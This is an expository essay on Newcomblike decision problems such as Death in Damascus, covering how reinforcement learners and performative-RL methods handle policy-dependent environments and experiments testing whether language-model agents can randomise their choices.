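Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use self-driving cars to introduce the problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat it the same way every day. The careful days will probably look better, because there are fewer accidents and trips take only a little longer. Now suppose a company deploys many of these cars and has them always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and start to cut them off, as people have reportedly done to real self-driving cars. Trips then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment correctly compared the two styles under a single reputation, but it didn't measure how other drivers would treat cars known to be careful.

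The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, can't represent this directly, because in it the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues let them depend on the policy as well. A Newcomblike decision process is a list

(S, A, T, R, γ)

where S is a set of states and A a set of actions. T(s, a, π) gives the next state, possibly at random, when the agent takes action a in state s while following policy π. R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward for moving from s to s′ in this way, and γ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that discounts later rewards. Unlike a game, the model doesn't assume that whatever responds to the policy does so rationally. This suits the example of the cars, since people often misjudge small risks of a crash.

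The travel-cost problem with a sampling predictor fits this model with a single state. If the policy stays with probability q, the rewards are:

staying: 0 with probability q, 10 with probability 1 − q

fleeing: 9 with probability q, −1 with probability 1 − q

The learner faces this problem over and over, and Death makes a new forecast each time from the policy then in use.

No new model is needed for an act predictor, because the odds of each reward depend only on the action. The learner finds that staying leaves it better off by the amount of the fare, so it learns to stay, like the evidentialist. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an early experiment in which unmodified learning algorithms, run on Newcomb's problem, arrived at the solution that maximizes expected utility, which is how taking one box is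 usually described. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the probabilities is more realistic for AI, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly while somebody with its source code knows the odds.

### Why a settled learner is ratifiable

Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate Q(a) of how much each action pays. In a problem with one state, the learner updates the estimate after each reward:

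new Q(a) = (1 − k) × old Q(a) + k × reward

The learning rate k is a number between 0 and 1 that usually shrinks over time. The learner mostly takes actions with high estimates but occasionally tries the others.

Their main theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. Once the policy has almost stopped changing, so has the environment, and the learner's estimates approach the true average rewards under that policy. If the policy still gave some probability to an action with a lower average reward than another, the learner would eventually detect the difference and stop taking the worse action, which means the policy had not converged.

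The theorem has two conditions. The learner must come to choose the highest-rated actions almost all the time, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles. The second condition holds for Q-learning and two other common methods if the learner never stops exploring, its learning rates shrink suitably, and the environment changes continuously with the policy.

This learner reaches the causalist's answer without any concept of cause. It compares actions under a single policy, so the odds of each forecast are the same for every action, just as the causalist holds the forecast fixed when comparing acts. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the policy takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. Taking one box then earns 10x on average, and taking both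 earns 10x + 5. Because taking both is always better by 5, the learner can settle only on that, and it earns 5. But the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5x, so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10.

The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, both actions carry a penalty of 100(x − ½)², where x is the probability of the first action, and the first action gives an extra reward of 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and gets an expected reward of about 0.5. But the first action's reward is higher by 1 whatever the value of x, so the learner drifts toward always taking it, which gives a reward of −24.

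A learner that stops exploring can avoid such losses by luck. If it keeps taking one box and never tries both, it never discovers the extra 5 and goes on earning 10. For learners with limited exploration, Bell and colleagues therefore prove only the weaker result that all the actions the final policy uses must earn the same reward. Every pure policy meets this condition because it uses only one action.

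The theorem doesn't cover methods that adjust a policy directly without estimating the value of each action. However, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports a similar effect from one such method, which pushed a language model toward defecting against copies of itself.

### Two learners in Damascus

In the original Death in Damascus, where travel is free, the even mixture is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one, so a learner that settles on a policy will do well. Whether it can settle depends on how it turns its value estimates into choices.

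An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores. When ε is small, one city always gets nearly all the probability, so the learner can't produce an even mixture. The theorem rules out convergence to any other policy, so this learner never settles. With ε at 0.01, it survives about 2% of the time, because Death nearly always draws the city the learner currently favors.

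A softmax learner chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is its estimate of the action's value and β is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. With accurate estimates in the travel-cost problem, it would stay with probability 0.542 at a temperature of 1 and 0.549 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature falls, this probability approaches the ratifiable 0.55 rather than 0.525, the best policy against a sampling predictor.

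At low temperatures, small errors in the learner's estimates can change the mixture a lot. At a temperature of 0.1, overestimating the advantage of staying by 0.2 raises the probability of staying from 0.55 to 0.9. The learner therefore needs time to improve its estimates before the temperature falls further.

Bell and colleagues tested this on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also the best policy and earns about 6.7. They set the temperature in round n to n raised to the power −α, so a larger α means faster cooling, and ran the learner for 5,000 rounds at least 20,000 times for each setting. They counted a run as successful if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, because a learner stuck on Aleppo would earn 5. The learner converged reliably if the cooling was slow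 enough, and the success rate showed a distinct kink at α = 0.5. A likely reason is that the error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so when α is above 0.5 the temperature drops below the size of the errors.

### The Repellor Problem

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that even a softmax learner may be unable to reach the only ratifiable policy. It has three actions, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If any of these is below one quarter, the average rewards are p₂ for the first action, p₃ for the second and p₁ for the third. If all three are at least one quarter, each action i also earns a bonus of

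4 × 13³ × pᵢ × (p₁ − ¼)(p₂ − ¼)(p₃ − ¼)

The only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third. But the bonus is larger for actions the policy uses more often, so this policy is hard to maintain. Suppose chance errors in the estimates move the learner to probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The three actions now give rewards of about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The first action's estimate therefore tends to rise relative to the others, the learner takes it still more often, and its lead grows. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, a city becomes less attractive as the learner goes there more often, which corrects small errors.

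Once the learner has moved far enough from the center, the bonus disappears and the rewards make it cycle through the actions. When it mostly takes the first action, the third has the highest reward. When it mostly takes the third, the second does, and when it mostly takes the second, the first does. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that keeps exploring while its temperature falls to zero will, with probability 1, never converge. This lowers its reward, because the even mixture is also the best policy, with a value of about 2.03. Any policy that gives some action a probability of one quarter or less has a value below 1/3.

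The formula is artificial, but a more familiar game may cause the same trouble. In what Bell and colleagues call Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent picks its move using the learner's own probabilities, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five simulated runs, the softmax learner's probability of playing rock didn't settle. Bell and colleagues conjecture that it can't settle, but they haven't proved it.

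A learner does better in this game by not converging. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 on average, the lowest average possible. Always playing rock earns 0, because the opponent always plays rock too. An ε-greedy learner with ε at 0.01 keeps changing which move it favors, but it plays its current favorite almost every time, so it loses only about 0.09 per round. Convergence is therefore a poor measure of success unless the ratifiable policy is also a good one.

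### What the learner does in the long run

A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action in a steady proportion of rounds. For learners that nearly always take their best-rated action, Bell and colleagues prove that if several actions each keep a lasting share of rounds, always taking any one of them must yield the same reward as always taking any other. Each of these actions must also be unstable, meaning that while the learner mostly takes it, some other action looks at least as good.

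These conditions allow any split between the cities in Death in Damascus, because always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. In the travel-cost problem, they rule out a fixed mix of staying and fleeing, because always staying earns 0 and always fleeing earns −1. The learner also can't flee in almost every round while continuing to explore, because its estimate for staying would remain at 0 or above. If the proportions settle, the learner stays in almost every round.

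While the learner mostly stays, an occasional trip to Aleppo earns 9, because Death is in Damascus. This raises the learner's estimate for fleeing above its estimate for staying, so it starts to flee, and Death follows. Each further trip earns −1, and after about nine of them the estimate for fleeing returns to its earlier value. Every exploratory trip therefore leads to about ten trips in all, and as exploration becomes rarer, these trips take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

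The learner ends up doing what an evidentialist would do against an act predictor, because it hardly ever randomizes and a sampling predictor can therefore foresee nearly all of its acts. The learner earns about 0 per round, but would have earned 4.5 by choosing with a fair coin.

Even the proportions may not settle. In simulations of Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the ε-greedy learner went through longer and longer periods of favoring one move, so the overall share of rock kept rising and falling. Bell and colleagues believe this share never settles, though they haven't proved this either.

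### Learning about whole policies

Researchers also study this setting under the name performative reinforcement learning. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is the same requirement as ratifiability. If the environment can change abruptly with the policy, a stable policy may not exist. For this case, Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a mixture of policies. The learner draws one policy each round, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The mixture is stable if no single alternative would have done better on average in the environments that the mixture produced.

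This helps with the threshold predictor, against whom no policy is ratifiable in the travel-cost problem. Suppose the man's probability of staying is just above one half in 55% of rounds and just below one half in the other 45%. Death is then in Damascus in 55% of rounds. With Death's locations unchanged, always staying would have earned 4.5 on average, and so would always fleeing. The mixture earns almost exactly the same, so the man can't regret his record as a whole. But in each round he still knows which city Death is in and would do better to choose the other.

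Mandal proves that Hedge, a standard learning method, reaches this kind of stability in problems with one state, however abruptly the environment responds. In problems with several states, Hedge guarantees only that the mixture passes a test that compares actions in the states the learner tends to visit, so a different overall plan might still do better. Mandal gives an example in which such a plan exists for every possible mixture.

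*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for the best policy instead of a stable one. It tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves toward those that earn more. In the travel-cost problem, a learner at the ratifiable 0.55 could try staying with probability 0.56, which earns 4.488, and with probability 0.54, which earns 4.508, and would then move down toward 0.525. A learner that rates single actions can't make this comparison, because it never measures how a change of policy affects the forecast.

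Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm finds the best policy in a reasonable number of steps, but only if the environment responds smoothly. They also add a bonus for randomness, which must be large compared with the environment's response, to the rewards. The bonus changes which policy counts as best, so the algorithm may not settle on exactly 0.525 in a problem where the forecast matters as much as it does here. Bell and colleagues had mentioned a similar approach, in which the learner predicts the value of a policy as a whole, but left open how practical it would be.

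### Planning for the worst case

The infra-Bayesian agent built by Aryal and colleagues, which picks the policy with the best worst case, doesn't have to assign probabilities to its hypotheses. In their Newcomb's problem, a predictor of accuracy α reads the probability x with which the agent takes one box, and forecasts "one box" with probability x(2α − 1) + 1 − α. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, the policy is worth

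10 × [x(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − x

Raising x changes this value at a rate of 20α − 11, which is positive exactly when α is above 0.55. This is why the agent switched from two boxes to one at that accuracy.

When an observation rules out some possible histories, an ordinary Bayesian discards them, but the infra-Bayesian agent records what its policy would have earned in them and adds this to the value of what remains. The addition can change which hypothesis is the worst, and it keeps the agent's later evaluations consistent with the ones it made before observing anything. An agent that chooses a mixture needs this kind of consistency to follow through on the option it draws.

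Aryal and colleagues tested learning separately, in tasks without a predictor. When they made hidden disasters possible in 99% of the simulated worlds, a Bayesian agent that began 99% sure there was no danger suffered a disaster in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In the Newcomb and Damascus problems, the agent had nothing to learn, so the experiments don't test whether it can discover from its rewards that Death responds to its policy.

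The theory behind the agent does address learning. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an online introduction, covers agents that meet the same Newcomb-like problem repeatedly, including versions with transparent boxes and blackmail letters. Such an agent is guaranteed to approach the best policy's results only if, roughly, the environment doesn't respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The travel-cost problem meets this condition, because Death forecasts a choice the man actually faces. But the guarantee applies to an idealized learner, and Aryal and colleagues' program handles only small problems with a short list of hypotheses.

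### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents described so far treat their own policy as separate from the world they are learning about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes both the environment and the agent. The agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, and treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in.

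This makes it an evidential agent. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates and gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it makes this cooperation possible and partly because it resembles how today's large prediction models work. Whether an agent reasons this way depends on details of how it is defined. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which studies a related self-predicting agent, notes that one definition of the agent's action values would make it a kind of causal decision theorist.

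If the agent gives some probability to the universe it is in, its predictions converge to the truth, including predictions about itself. But it is hard to find a set of universes that includes the agent, because an agent that plans over a set of possibilities is usually more complex than anything in the set, and adding the agent to the set changes its plans. A program that requests a forecast of its own action and then does the opposite seems to make a consistent forecast impossible.

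In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) solved this for agents that don't include themselves in their model of the world. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will give a certain output with more than a certain probability. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. When the contrary program queries the oracle about which of its two acts is more likely, the oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program does each act half the time and the forecast is consistent. Meulemans and colleagues extend this method to agents that do model themselves, and add a new device for the same purpose.

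If Death consulted such an oracle, he would be a threshold predictor without a fixed rule for ties. In the travel-cost problem, the man could then stay with probability 0.5 while the oracle sent Death to Damascus with probability 0.55. Both cities would be worth 4.5 to the man, so he would have no reason to change. These probabilities match the equilibrium of the game in which Death tries to win. Against an ordinary threshold predictor, the man has no ratifiable policy because the rule for ties is fixed.

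But accurate predictions don't guarantee a good policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each does what is best by its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Its beliefs about acts it never takes can still be wrong. Suppose a man facing a sampling predictor always stays, because he believes that Death would be in Aleppo if he fled. He dies every time, as he predicted, and never learns that fleeing once would have saved him. Against an act predictor, the same belief would be correct and staying would be the best policy, but he can't learn from his own experience which predictor he faces.

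The framework therefore shows that an agent can, in principle, form consistent beliefs about a world that contains both itself and its predictor. But its results are theorems about idealized agents, some of which consider every computable universe. They don't show how a trained system would behave in the Death in Damascus problem.

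## Whether language-model agents can randomise

Many software agents now run on large language models. Suppose a designer puts one in the place of the man in Damascus and tells it to stay with probability 0.55, the ratifiable policy against a sampling predictor. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that, without a tool for drawing random numbers, the model would stay in Damascus nearly every time, so Death would be waiting for it there.

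An agent without such instructions must first recognize that being predictable is a disadvantage and work out the right probabilities before it can produce choices that follow them. If it fails at any of these steps, an observer may just see it repeat the same choice, so researchers have designed experiments to test these abilities separately.

### Where a model's chance comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a separate sampling step draws one token using the softmax learner's formula, including its temperature, with these scores in place of value estimates. At a temperature of zero, the sampling step always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. At higher temperatures, the draw depends on a random seed. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) therefore describes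 a model's output as a fixed function of its prompt, temperature and seed.

*Heads or Tails* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can fail to imitate a coin. If its scores only slightly favor "heads", always choosing the highest-scoring option will produce heads every time, and drawing at random according to the scores would mostly fix this. But if the scores are far from even, random draws will have the same bias.

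Wrong scores are usually the bigger problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the older model GPT-4o for single draws from stated distributions. In some cases the leading answer's score was more than 14 above the next one. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the leading answer about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) times as likely as the next. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the maximum was 2. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%.

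The same model could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. Jang and colleagues measured errors on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. When the model wrote out the probabilities in a single reply, its average error was 0.03. When it gave one draw per reply, the error was at least 0.43 with each of the eight prompts they used.

Some of the trouble comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one family of models whose developers released every stage, the error rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 at the end. Yang and Zhang (2025) suspect in *Failure to Mix* that the cause is reinforcement learning on problems with a single correct answer, which rewards a model for always giving its best guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues found a similar decline in a model whose developers say it was trained to imitate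 examples, without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Following stated probabilities

The economist Joshua Foster has run the most detailed experiments on this question. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In one task, which had no opponent and no prizes, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100 and started a new conversation for each decision. Each downloadable model made 4,320 decisions in each condition, and each commercial model made 1,080.

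When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 of their decisions with unequal probabilities. Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times, but exactly following the instructions would have meant choosing it about 166 times. Qwen and Gemma never chose it in 3,840 decisions each, and Nemotron chose it 46 times. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first.

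Yang and Zhang had found the same abrupt switch in earlier models. When they asked for "1" with probability 0.49 and "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature made almost no difference. When asked for even odds, the model favored certain words, such as "sun" over "moon", but it never chose the favored word when asked to give it a probability of 0.49.

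In the travel-cost problem, a model that behaves this way turns a policy of 0.55 into one of always staying. Against a sampling predictor, its expected value falls from 4.5 to 0. The same would happen to the best policy, 0.525. Asking for a fair coin is safer but still unreliable. At even odds, Luna chose the letter named first in the instruction 84% of the time. A program that stayed that often would have an expected value of about 2.5 against a sampling predictor and 1.4 against a threshold predictor, compared with 4.5 for a real coin.

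### A game with one large prize

Foster's other task tests whether a model will decide to randomize without being told to. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt used the game with human subjects in 2001. The Row player wants to match the Column player, who wants to avoid a match. With a base prize of $100, the version with the largest prize has these payoffs, Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
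|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

If Row plays Top with probability t, Column earns 100t + 200(1 − t) from Left and 200t + 100(1 − t) from Right. These are equal at t = 0.5, so Row has to play Top half the time in equilibrium. Row's $800 prize doesn't appear in this calculation and affects only Column's equilibrium strategy. Column has to play Left with probability 1/8 to make Row's two actions equally good. If the large prize is k times the base prize, this probability is 1/k.

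Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and used imaginary base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings for every outcome. It labelled the actions with neutral letters, didn't suggest randomising, and didn't tell the model to earn as much as possible. Each downloadable model made 8,640 decisions in each condition, and each commercial model made 2,160.

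With reasoning on and k at 8, all six models favored their own large prize as Row, choosing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, although equilibrium requires 50%. Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose it 96% of the time. The models differed more as Column, where equilibrium requires Left in 12.5% of replies. Haiku chose it in 16.7%, Nemotron in 46.9% and Gemini in none.

Choosing Top isn't obviously a mistake in a single game against a stranger. If Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Top earns $450 on average and Bottom earns $150. But an opponent who foresees Top will play Right, leaving Row with $100, whereas Row's equilibrium play would earn $187.50 on average. The result therefore shows how vulnerable the models would be to a good predictor, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudged the opponent described in the prompt.

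Their written reasoning shows that the models seldom failed because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of 68 replies, and in all those from Gemma and Qwen, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In some Column replies, the model chose Right because the equilibrium gives it the higher probability, which is the same error as turning 0.55 into certainty. In others, the model noted that both actions would earn the same and broke the tie by the players' combined earnings. Gibbard's puzzle about why anyone should follow the coin arises here too, and whatever a model uses to break the tie may be easy to predict.

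### When an average of one half hides fixed choices

When k is 2, both players should choose each action half the time. As Row, all six models chose Top in 49% to 50% of replies, but this isn't evidence that they randomised, because they almost always chose whichever letter the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies, and each of the others did so in at least 96%. Foster wrote 12 versions of every prompt, using three pairs of letters and swapping both their meanings and their order. Top came first in half the versions, so a model that always chose the first letter chose Top half the time.

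Comparing replies to identical prompts avoids this problem. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. When Foster paired replies to the same version of the k = 2 game, the models playing Row made the same choice in 94% to 100% of pairs. Someone who had tried the same prompt once on another copy could have predicted the choice almost perfectly.

Other details of a prompt can have similar effects. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked for a random choice among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", and found that reordering the list changed which words the model favored. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models' simulated coin tosses were nearly fair in one language but strongly favored one side in another. The task matters too. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian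 Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) ran GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 1 and found that it behaved almost deterministically when estimating a coin's bias but not when estimating life expectancy. A test on one kind of prompt is therefore poor evidence about how an agent will behave on another.

### Deciding to use chance

An experimenter can test whether a model recognises that it should randomise by supplying the randomness. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) did this with a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses of different speeds. In every round, both players pick an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse scores a point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each choice, the program privately offered the model a randomly drawn horse, so the model could randomise just by accepting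 it.

The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored these offers under every prompt. Three stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) accepted them much more often when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. Against weak opponents, they sensibly stopped randomizing and exploited the opponents' patterns. A prompt that mentioned Tian Ji and encouraged clever strategies sometimes made even strong models return to deterministic play.

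Yang's measure is coarse. When seven horses were left, it multiplied the odds that a model was randomizing by 4.6 if the model chose the offered horse and by 0.4 if it chose another, so a model that randomized in some other way would count as following its own plan. Each pair of models also played only ten tournaments per prompt.

Foster gave newer models more freedom. A tool returned a random number between 0 and 1, and the prompt said the model could use it "if you find it useful". The model decided what to do with the number and gave its own final answer. When given the probabilities, all six models used the tool in almost every decision and followed the probabilities closely, but they differed widely in the game.

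The table shows how often each model used the tool when playing Row with k = 8, and how often it chose Top without and with the tool. The last two columns show how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn by exploiting the model, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

| Model | Used the tool | Top, without | Top, with | Opponent's gain, without | Opponent's gain, with |
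|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 98% | 95% | 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Luna | 80% | 98% | 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron | 92% | 97% | 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen | 55% | 99% | 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini | 38% | 99% | 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 1% | 100% | 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions when k was 2 and in only 7% when k was higher. It apparently randomised when the options looked tied but not when one prize stood out. Nemotron used the tool in most decisions but with the wrong probabilities. As Column with k at 8, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. With the tool, only Haiku's and Luna's choices gave an opponent no statistically clear advantage.

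The opponent in these calculations was hypothetical. For each version of the prompt, Foster used half of the model's replies to find the opponent's best action and the other half to calculate what that action would earn. This needed only 20 past replies per version from a downloadable model and 5 from a commercial one.

The game prompt also gave no hint that the other player might be good at prediction. But a clear warning doesn't make a model's choices random. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, and to give each server an equal chance of inspection so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit them. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time against truly random inspections, but one who attacked the least-inspected server would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against the models.

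### Showing a model its own record

A model in a new conversation can't tell that it has stayed in Damascus a hundred times before. Foster therefore had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities while seeing its earlier choices. At even odds, this brought the overall frequencies of five models to between 49% and 55%. But these models mostly alternated, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about 50% for a fair coin, so an opponent who had seen the last choice could usually predict the next.

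The sequences were also too regular. At equal odds, all 48 of Gemma's contained exactly five of each letter, whereas ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. When one letter's stated probability was 1/3, Gemma chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, but random draws would do so in about 12. The commercial models and Nemotron still chose the likelier letter almost every time when the odds were unequal.

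Yang and Zhang saw similar regularity when they asked for ten answers in one reply. Such regularity may also explain why *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) seems to contradict the other results. It describes generating samples as a surprising strength of large models, because their samples sometimes matched a distribution more closely than a true random sampler's would. If a model achieves this match by filling quotas, its next choice becomes easier to predict.

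A record wouldn't help an agent that meets Death only once. Even Gemma and Qwen, which used their records to fill quotas, almost never chose the less likely letter in the first decision of a sequence.

### Getting more chance out of the model itself

Misaki and Akiba found a prompt that helps models randomise better without a tool. It tells the model to write a random string of characters first and then use the string to choose. Models often added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options. To stay with probability 0.55, a model could divide the sum by 100 and stay if the remainder is below 55. Small biases in the individual characters largely cancel out if the string is long enough.

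With this prompt, the choices of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models known for long reasoning, came close to those of a standard random number generator. The method also produced roughly even scores in 100-game rock-paper-scissors matches against ten pattern-seeking programs, although the programs could see every past move and the model could not. It works less well with small models, which make arithmetic mistakes. A model that uses only the first character of its string will also reproduce any bias in that character. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes another prompt, which asks the model to accept or reject a value drawn from a known distribution.

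Training can correct the scores themselves, but ordinary rewards don't suit the task, because no single answer is right or wrong. One common method samples a group of answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the trainer scores the whole group on how well it matches the target, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, instead reward each answer by

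2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other answers)

Suppose the target is to stay with probability 0.55, but 80% of the other answers are "stay". A "stay" answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.55 − 0.80) = −0.5, and a "flee" answer gets 2 × (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.5, so training makes fleeing more likely.

They trained a small model this way. Before training, it gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt asked for 0.005. Afterward it gave heads 0.041, much closer but still about eight times the target. Training also removed 36% of the model's error on kinds of distribution it hadn't practiced. The failure is therefore at least partly fixable, but a program trained this way would still need testing on the particular choice it will face.

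### What each predictor can foresee

A predictor who has the model's weights (the numbers set in training), prompt, temperature and seed can run a copy and get the same answer, so she is an act predictor. Writing a random string first doesn't help the model, because her copy writes the same string. At a temperature of zero, she doesn't need the seed. Misaki and Akiba found that strings written at this temperature grow more complex as the model reasons for longer, but she can still reproduce them. The best policy against her is still to stay every time.

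A predictor who has the weights and prompt but not the seed is a sampling predictor if she runs a copy of the program once, and can act as a threshold predictor if she runs it many times. The program can in principle protect itself from her by randomizing, but if it stays 99% of the time, a single run of the copy will match its choice 98% of the time, so hiding the seed gives it almost no protection. The random-string prompt and the training method help by making the choice depend substantially on the seed.

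Someone who has only seen past answers can do nearly as well if the model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because she then needs just one earlier answer to that prompt. If her records don't include the prompts, she may see an even split of answers and wrongly conclude that the model is unpredictable. Changing the order of the options could mislead her, but only until she sees the order. Her records can also come from other users, because copies of the same model deployed with similar prompts share the same tendencies.

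### What an outside source of chance repairs

Giving a model random numbers from an outside source removes most of its error in following stated probabilities. In Foster's experiments, the random-number tool cut the six models' average errors from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. The models only had to compare a number with a threshold. Gu and colleagues also found that models could reliably turn a supplied random number into a draw from a simple distribution, although small models failed at harder conversions.

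Giving a model the tool doesn't ensure that the model will use it or choose the right probabilities, as Gemma and Nemotron showed. Foster suggests that someone who already knows the right probabilities should give the model both the probabilities and the tool. In the travel-cost problem, the designer can go further and have a few lines of ordinary code draw the number and carry out the act, so that the model can't change the choice after the draw.

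The predictor must also be unable to reproduce the outside source's output. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the models correctly called a random number function but kept getting the same result, probably because the environment restarted from the same hidden seed each time. Telling the models to seed the function from the clock helped, but older models didn't always do it, and runs started at almost the same moment could still favor certain numbers. Foster's tool deliberately calculated its numbers from a stored master seed so that others could check the experiment. The models never saw that seed, but if Death had it, he could reproduce every draw and predict which city the agent would choose.

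## Whether a missing stable answer shows the problem is confused

Every response so far has taken the decision problem as given, but a problem with no stable answer may itself be flawed. It may be contradictory, because it requires a correct forecast that nobody could make, or incomplete, because it leaves out something about the predictor that affects the answer. If it is neither, the agent faces a real difficulty that a theory of rational choice has to deal with.

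### Forecasts that cannot be correct

A man determined to go to whichever city Death doesn't name will prove wrong any forecast Death reads to him. A story in which Death tells this man a correct forecast is therefore contradictory.

To check for this fault, list the possible forecasts and work out what the agent would do after each one. Let f(x) be what the agent does if the forecast is x. The forecast is correct only if

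f(x) = x

Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point of f. Three kinds of agent give different results:

| Agent | Act if the forecast is "Damascus" | Act if the forecast is "Aleppo" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the forecast and defies it | Aleppo | Damascus | None |
| Hears the forecast and follows it | Damascus | Aleppo | Both |
| Never learns the forecast and stays | Damascus | Damascus | "Damascus" |

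In Gibbard and Harper's story, the man never sees the book, so the entry doesn't affect what he does, and exactly one possible entry is correct. His wavering doesn't change this, because he responds to his beliefs about the entry, not to the entry itself.

The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is less clearly coherent. Neal points out that some participants might take both boxes if they see the million and only the empty box if they don't, so no forecast about them can be correct. Others might do the reverse, so any forecast about them is correct. Describing the predictor as 99% accurate about everyone therefore assumes that almost nobody chooses in the first way.

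An agent may be able to defy a forecast without hearing it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he gets. He has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before he chooses, even if the forecast is kept secret. If it implies that he will do one thing, he does another. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false forecast or none.

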